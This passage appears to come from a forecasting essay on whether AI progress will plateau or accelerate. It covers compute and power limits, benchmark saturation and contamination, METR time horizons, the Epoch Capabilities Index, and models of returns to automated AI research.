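Each generation multiplies the remaining error by (1 − α<sub>t</sub>). Zenil first argued that the system must degenerate if the outside share shrinks towards zero, and that a fully autonomous AI would meet this condition. His revised version corrects the claim. In this model, the error can still vanish as the share shrinks, provided enough correction accumulates. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the remaining error is also 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and it eventually vanishes. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error remains permanently.

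The assumption of a closed loop fails when a program can check the model's output. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which five are valid. A proof checker rejects the other 95, and the developers train the next model on the five. The model wrote all of this training data, but the checker raised the share of valid proofs from 5% to 100%. Zenil accepts this and counts proof checkers, code execution and the rules of Go as outside signals. Web Directions describes a blog post that left out such conditions and presented the theorem as proof that AI cannot improve itself.

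Training with a proof checker works only if the model sometimes finds a valid proof, so developers need problems at the edge of the model's ability. Zenil's remaining worry is about work where the standard of success must improve along with the model, such as deciding what to measure in an unfamiliar branch of science. For the next year or two, this predicts continued gains in mathematics and coding but slower ones where only a person or another model can judge the result. Labs can pay for expert judgement or run real experiments, but both are slower than running a proof checker.

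### Data, chips, power and money

Labs have already trained on much of the best human text, and people don't write new text fast enough to keep up with growing training runs. Genewein and colleagues think labs may overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by training on data that models generate while acting in simulations and in the real world. The quality of that data depends on feedback from outside the model, so the shortage should hurt factual knowledge more than mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

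The argument from money and chips is easier to quantify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much from the same compute. They stress that each estimate is uncertain. Multiplied together, the estimates imply that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. The table below shows what happens if one source of growth stops, assuming that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

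| What changes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace of progress compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25-fold | 100% |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 62% |
| Labs add no computing capacity at all | 3-fold | 45% |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve only 1.2-fold a year | 1.8-fold | 24% |

Only the last case meets the previous section's standard for a plateau, which is a quarter of the earlier pace. A freeze in spending would cause a serious slowdown, but not a plateau by itself. The real effect would be larger than the table shows, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

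A shortage of electricity could stop training runs from growing even if investors were willing to pay for larger ones. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that continues and chips become 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year, the power needed for the largest run will grow about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-megawatt requirement would reach about 700 megawatts in two years and 1.9 gigawatts in three, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Labs can ease the problem by training for longer or across several sites. The first signs of a power shortage would be delayed data centres and idle chips, while models of a given size kept improving.

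Carlini's historical example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. Its funding rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Then its share halved within five years and never recovered, and the United States never built a moon base. The government had paid for fast progress by brute force and stopped paying before rockets reached a physical limit. Unlike NASA, AI developers have customers, but their spending could still exceed what those customers will pay.

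### Ceilings for a given amount of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether ability would stop growing if compute did. It covers thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and combines about 5,000 existing results with tests of about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026.

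For each of six benchmarks, one study fitted an S-shaped curve for the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of initial training compute. It fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the ceiling at each level of compute had not changed, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above the curve.

The share was within two percentage points of that figure on four of the six benchmarks, those covering general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning puzzle. The newest models also mostly stayed under the old curves. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising. Instruction following was a milder exception in the earliest comparison.

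The contrast is clearest among models with 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, their best attainable score on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. A small model can still use a lot of training compute if its developers train it on enough text, and most of the improvement in mathematics occurred at high levels of training compute.

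These ceilings all rise with more compute, so they are not limits on AI as a whole. But they are the best evidence that, if initial training runs stopped growing, knowledge-heavy abilities might level off within a year or so while mathematics kept improving. The ceilings also raise some doubt about the threefold yearly gain from algorithms in the table above, because a gain that large should have raised scores for a given amount of compute on more than two benchmarks. This mismatch may be because Zhang and colleagues studied open-weight models, which may lag behind private methods. They also counted only initial training compute, so some of the rise in mathematics may come from compute that developers used in later training.

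### When a flat score is the test's fault

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in Chollet's series, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The test is saturated, which looks like a plateau on a chart. Two of these models differ widely on the harder ARC-AGI-3, where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35% and GPT-6 scored 99.95%.

Wrong answer keys can create a ceiling far below 100%. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected or removed 42% of them in June 2026. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been unanswerable as written, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Scores rose after the corrections, but models ranked in broadly the same order, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath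 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Scores also depend on the test setup. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) because more models were running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with one that kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves. A few months earlier, ARC Prize had listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.6 beat Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16%, when run with a newer interface and two extra settings. Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

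Contamination, where test questions or answers leak into the training data, usually has the opposite effect. It raises scores and can hide a real plateau. The simplest check is to compare scores on problems the developer could have seen with scores on problems it couldn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch had kept back, the reverse of what contamination would cause. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

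In another check, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after a 2025 mathematics competition did better on it than their scores on an older test would predict. Across 90 results, these models did slightly better than predicted, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.15).

A lab can also prepare for a test without seeing it. In remarks to Fast Company, reproduced in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet describes labs trying "to guess in advance every possible task" in the ARC style. A model trained this way may do well on ARC but gain little elsewhere. Detecting this requires a test with a different format.

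### Four tests built to expose limits

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, so a model's failures can't be explained by impossible puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 that December.

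*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve every game. At launch in March 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games, but six months later GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people.

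FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems with exact answers. According to Epoch AI, the hardest FrontierMath problems take a researcher in the field several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on the corrected set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination can't explain most of that last score, because a model that misses about one problem in 40 must have solved nearly all of the problems that Epoch kept from OpenAI.

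The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The latest scores are in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The early FrontierMath score in the table comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

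| Test | Launched | Early score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Oct 2025 | 2.5% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, Nov 2026) |

### What fast saturation refutes

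Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to something specific that language models won't be able to do. One example he offers is the claim that they can't generalise from a small amount of data, and so could never learn a new board game just from reading the rules. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't even provide the rules, and its results refute that claim and weaken Lunt's case for a plateau.

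The scores also show how a limit on one method can look like a limit on AI. In early 2025 Carlini saw a possible plateau in GPT-4.5, which cost far more than GPT-4 but did only slightly better on most benchmarks. According to The Decoder, Chollet pointed out that it scored about 10% on the original ARC test, where people scored above 95%. Both had good evidence that enlarging the initial training run was bringing little gain. Progress after that came largely from later training on problems with checkable answers and from letting models reason for longer.

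However, the speed of saturation overstates the speed of general progress. Designers of these tests look for tasks that current models fail. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 problems, finds that today's best model solves 500, and keeps only the 500 it failed. The model now scores zero, although its ability hasn't changed. A slightly better model will then seem like a large improvement. Labs also work hard on famous tests, so a broad index such as the ECI is a better measure of overall pace.

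AI could still hit a ceiling in open-ended work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of human-level AI. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. But the best score by any model on that index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which doesn't suggest a ceiling there either.

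Tests made of unsolved problems leave more room for scores to rise. Epoch AI built one from questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of its 68 problems in the main run and five across all attempts. This low score is weak evidence for a ceiling, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 started even lower and that test lasted about six months before models scored well on it. High test scores also don't refute the arguments that power and money will limit progress, since they are little evidence of whether anyone can afford a training run ten times larger.

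### Observations that would support a real ceiling

The first two observations together would be strong evidence of a plateau. The others would help to identify its cause.

- The highest ECI score rises less than a quarter as much in a year as in the year before, with no cut in training compute and no deliberate slowdown.
- Scores stall on several tests where the best model still fails at least a third of the items, experts have checked the answers, and people can solve the items that models fail.
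- More reasoning time, different settings and better harnesses no longer raise those scores.
- Developers with different training methods get stuck at about the same level.
- Mathematics and coding stall too, even though programs can check the work and supply as much feedback as a lab can afford.
- The compute needed to reach a fixed score stops falling. If it keeps falling while the best score stays flat, a shortage of chips, power or money is the more likely cause.
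- A developer uses ten times as much compute on a new model, including its later training, and the model does no better on fresh problems or paid work.
- New architectures stall at the same level as the Transformer, which would suggest that the limit applies to more than one method.

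## Extrapolating a capability trend

If no ceiling has shown up yet, the simplest forecast extends the trend in past measurements. Forecasters mostly use two scales, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Extending either trend takes only simple arithmetic, but it is harder to know what the scale measures and whether the slope will last.

### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a skilled person a few seconds. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster.

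Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Each AI then tries each task about eight times. It succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to that decline:

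p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For an AI with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 36% on a four-hour task.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks close to that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model on a task it failed therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

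### From seven months to four

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. But o3 was above the line, and they suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

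METR revised its task set in January 2026. The new set has 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Most forecasters now use the middle figure, a little over four months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, and a four-month doubling time by eight.

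Part of the change in the doubling time came from the new task set. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
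| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | About 12 hours | 6 to 98 hours, before a correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's task time horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

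Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The overall trend still holds, because the paper's estimate of each model's ability, which draws on every task, matched METR's line almost perfectly after rescaling. But rapid growth over one part of the scale could be a quirk of the tasks.

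### The tasks run out

METR's longest task takes a person about 30 hours. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called even the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The best models fail few of the tasks, so a few more successes or failures can change the measurement a lot. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

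The later evaluations compare models less precisely. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The results were consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". By September, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check.

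METR returned to the problem in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people.

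The old task set can no longer distinguish between the two doubling times. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, a seven-month doubling time implies a frontier horizon of about 32 hours by December, and a four-month one implies about 68. Both exceed the longest task in the set. Longer tasks would help, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond one day, difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way. Two-week tasks might be barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, or far harder.

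### One scale from many benchmarks

The ECI avoids some of this trouble because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. It works even though no model has taken every test. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is stronger, which helps show how hard test 3 is compared with test 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

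Three unknowns explain each score: the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope α.

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The fit does not use the models' release dates or training compute, so when capability rises in a nearly straight line over time, that trend comes from the scores rather than from an assumption built into the fit.

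ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point changes scores more on some benchmarks than on others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the range, one ECI point adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI.

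ECI points also translate roughly into task length. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At that rate, a four-month doubling time corresponds to 15 points a year and a seven-month doubling time to about nine. A forecaster can tell those two trends apart on the ECI, although the conversion may have changed since the launch.

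Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace. Their best-fitting break came in April 2024, after which frontier capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This roughly agrees with METR's results, in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. In a test on simulated data, the method detected a doubling of pace in 38% of cases where nothing had changed, though it also detected real doublings within two or three months when the data were moderately noisy. A bend in the ECI is therefore a good reason to look for other evidence before revising a forecast.

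Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that the gaps between ECI scores, like those between IQ scores, depend on modelling assumptions, so going from 140 to 150 is not necessarily as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140. Developers also write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the ECI is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks, though the index can still rank models and help show whether progress has stopped.

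### A month-long task in 2027 or 2028

Extrapolations of the time horizon often aim at 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month. Kwa and colleagues chose this target partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. The calculation has two steps:

number of doublings = log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ starting horizon)

time needed = number of doublings × doubling time

A month-long task is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times the 12 hours AI had reached in February 2026, or 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach month-long tasks after 15 months, in about May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would get there after nearly 27 months, in spring 2028. METR's fastest estimate, 89 days per doubling, gives January 2027.

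An error in the starting point moves the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the true horizon was half the estimate, AI needs one more doubling, which delays the date by four or seven months, depending on the doubling time. The choice of success rate moves the date more. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or two to two and a half doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, at the old pace, a task took about 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success. The gap has since widened for some models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of only about one hour.

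| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026, low end | 8.5 hours | 4.3 | Aug 2027 | Sept 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, estimate | 16 hours | 3.4 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, high end | 55 hours | 1.6 | Sept 2026 | Feb 2027 |
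| Opus 4.6 at 80% success | 1 hour | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

If the high end of the Mythos Preview interval is right, AI may already have reached a time horizon of 167 hours. The last row is the relevant one for anyone who wants AI that can work unsupervised for a month, and even an 80% success rate is too low for most jobs. METR does not report horizons at 99% because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

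So far, extrapolating with a seven-month doubling time has given dates that were too late. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when AI could complete a month-long task was mid-2029. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that the same pace implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview was probably close to that in March of that year.

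### An S-curve that levelled off too early

The same data can support a plateau. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. On that curve, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. They said their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

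The fitted S-curve nevertheless implies that the trend will level off at roughly 200 minutes, a little over three hours. A curve of this type is at half its final height at the turning point, and METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released a few weeks before the turning point, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released a month after it. By the end of November 2025, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the data, was above the curve's maximum, although its interval was wide enough to leave doubt. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, is more than twice that maximum.

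How Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain why the forecast missed. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error on GPT-5 counted as much as a ten-minute error on GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. As a result, a handful of models from 2025 determined the curve's shape. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the early models more weight.

Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the later training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to the exponential one until July 2026 and then flattened. METR's findings from September and November count against a plateau that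 soon, at least for work that a program can check. The measured horizons had also exceeded both forecasts by then. The newest AI model in the forecasts' data had a horizon of 173 minutes, and doubling that every seven months would have given only about six hours by July.

Early data seldom show whether a trend is an exponential or an S-curve, because the first part of an S-curve is almost exponential. If the two start out together, the S-curve is only 11% lower three doublings before its turning point, 20% lower two doublings before, 33% lower one doubling before, and 50% lower at the turning point itself. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so a gap of that size is easy to miss until after the turning point. METR also doesn't fit S-curves because, with data from only the left side, tiny changes in the data produce wildly different final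 heights.

The data up to 2025 couldn't rule out a plateau at three hours, and the data up to 2026 can't rule out one at 300 hours. Ge and colleagues also prove that several S-curves multiplied together, each turning later than the one before, keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one turns. On their account, extending the straight line on METR's chart assumes that researchers will keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning. Their account may be true, and it would explain why people keep predicting a plateau just before the next method arrives. But a sceptic who uses this argument should name the date or the level at which the last curve turns. The June 2025 curve included such a prediction, so later measurements could refute it.

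### When the doubling time itself shrinks

Other forecasters expect a faster-than-exponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months, so a trend that starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach an infinite horizon in June 2029.

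An infinite horizon means only that AI has at least a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks of any length. Todd reports the usual argument for expecting one, which is that once AI has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks, it should manage tasks of several months too. One reader replied that junior programmers who can handle a project of several weeks aren't necessarily ready to lead one of several years, which suggests that long projects may need skills that short ones don't.

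The argument also has a statistical version. For newer models, success falls off less steeply as tasks get longer. If success fell off no faster for AI than for people, AI could keep pace with people at every task length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* acknowledges that this trend is noisy and became statistically significant across all companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. It favors extrapolating the horizon directly.

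At least one such curve has been too high so far. The faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, as a reader noted in a discussion on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6's was about an hour in February 2026. METR also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did.

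The speed-up since 2024 doesn't settle whether doubling times fell once, from seven months to four, or have begun a steady decline. The two possibilities give similar dates at first. In the example above, AI reaches 167 hours in March 2027 if doubling times keep shrinking and in May if they don't. For a 2,000-hour task, about a working year, the gap grows to eight months, with dates of November 2027 and July 2028. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs several more doublings, each measured precisely enough to show whether it was shorter than the last.

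### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. Most jobs have none of these features. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. They found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This is a reason to use the measured rate of improvement but to doubt that AI can do real work of the measured length.

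The level of the trend could be well off. On real changes taken from METR's own software, outside contractors needed five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times. A 12-hour horizon in contractor time might therefore equal between 40 minutes and two and a half hours for someone who knows the code. Measured in maintainer time, reaching a month-long task would take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings than in contractor time, which adds nine to 17 months at the faster pace.

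A model can pass an automatic test without being able to do the job. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model can do the job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the two models with the highest ECI both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

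Outside software, the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for AI. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of paid work, in which human time hardly predicted whether AI could do a task.

### What has been feeding the trend

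A trend line doesn't model the causes of past growth, so extrapolating it assumes that those causes, such as rising training compute, will continue. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability on their original scale rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed fixed. At that slower rate, a four-month doubling time would stretch to a little over seven months, and the May 2027 date would move to spring 2028. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the delay could be much longer or hardly noticeable. This calculation also leaves out the compute needed for research on algorithms.

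Reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks, may have given a boost that can't be repeated. Suppose it starts at 1% of a lab's training compute. Making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%, but the next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that makes it more than five times as large. Labs could therefore expand this training very quickly, but only for a short time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 data, therefore predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be.

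The slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026. METR called Mythos 5 roughly on trend and found continuing exponential gains on checkable tasks, and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has been rising faster than before. The prediction's deadline is still a year away. But a single strong model is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. When Mythos Preview seemed to show six months of progress in two, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. It cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and a lab can't make its model five times larger every two months.

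### No horizon that means full automation

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not give a date for recursive self-improvement, because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to do all AI research. One month is a convenient but arbitrary target. After testing Mythos 5, METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a six-month horizon would let AI companies do research about twice as fast, which is still far from doing it without people.

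This uncertainty is larger than most of the others. Suppose full automation needs a horizon somewhere between one working month and ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The upper figure is 120 times the lower, or 6.9 doublings. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 with a four-month doubling time, full automation could arrive between May 2027 and August 2029. With a seven-month doubling time, the range runs from spring 2028 to spring 2032. The range would be wider if some of the work, such as deciding which problem is worth a year of effort, doesn't get easier for AI as its horizon grows.

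## Modelling whether self-improvement can sustain itself

A trend line can't show whether AI's help with AI research will speed up progress, because it also reflects growing budgets and staff. To separate these effects, forecasters use models adapted from the economics of innovation. In these models, research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software supplies more research effort, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Self-improvement speeds up by itself if the extra effort grows faster than the difficulty.

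### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Imagine a lab that has automated all of its research and can't get more chips. Let A be its software efficiency, meaning how much AI work it gets from each chip, and let Q be all the research effort it has ever put in. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Returns to research (r) is the number of times A doubles when Q doubles. If both start at 1, then

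A = Q<sup>r</sup>

The AI researchers add to Q at a rate proportional to A, so for some constant k,

dQ/dt = k·Q<sup>r</sup>

At r = 1 this is the equation for compound interest. Above 1 it gives hyperbolic growth, and below 1 the growth rate keeps falling.

Counting doublings gives the same threshold. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the one before, but the lab now has twice the workforce.

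time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2

At r = 1, the effort needed and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last. At r = 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times the effort and takes 35% longer. At r = 1.3, it needs 1.70 times the effort and takes 15% less time. The table shows the length of five rounds in months for a lab whose first doubling takes a year.

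| Software efficiency reaches | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 16.2 | 12 | 10.2 |
| 8 times | 21.7 | 12 | 8.7 |
| 16 times | 29.3 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 32 times | 39.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Total | 118.5 | 60 | 44.7 |

At r = 0.7, progress slows but never stops. Ten doublings would take about 53 years, compared with a little over five at r = 1.3. The two labs are hard to tell apart at first because they complete their second doubling only six months apart. At r = 1.3, the doubling times never add up to more than about 81 months, however many doublings there are, so the equation reaches infinity at that date, though a real lab would run into some other limit first.

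### What past progress implies about r

Researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster, which puts r above 1. If so, full automation would make progress accelerate, at least for a time.

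Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, reach a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite an analysis of three areas of AI research, with best estimates of r ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation.

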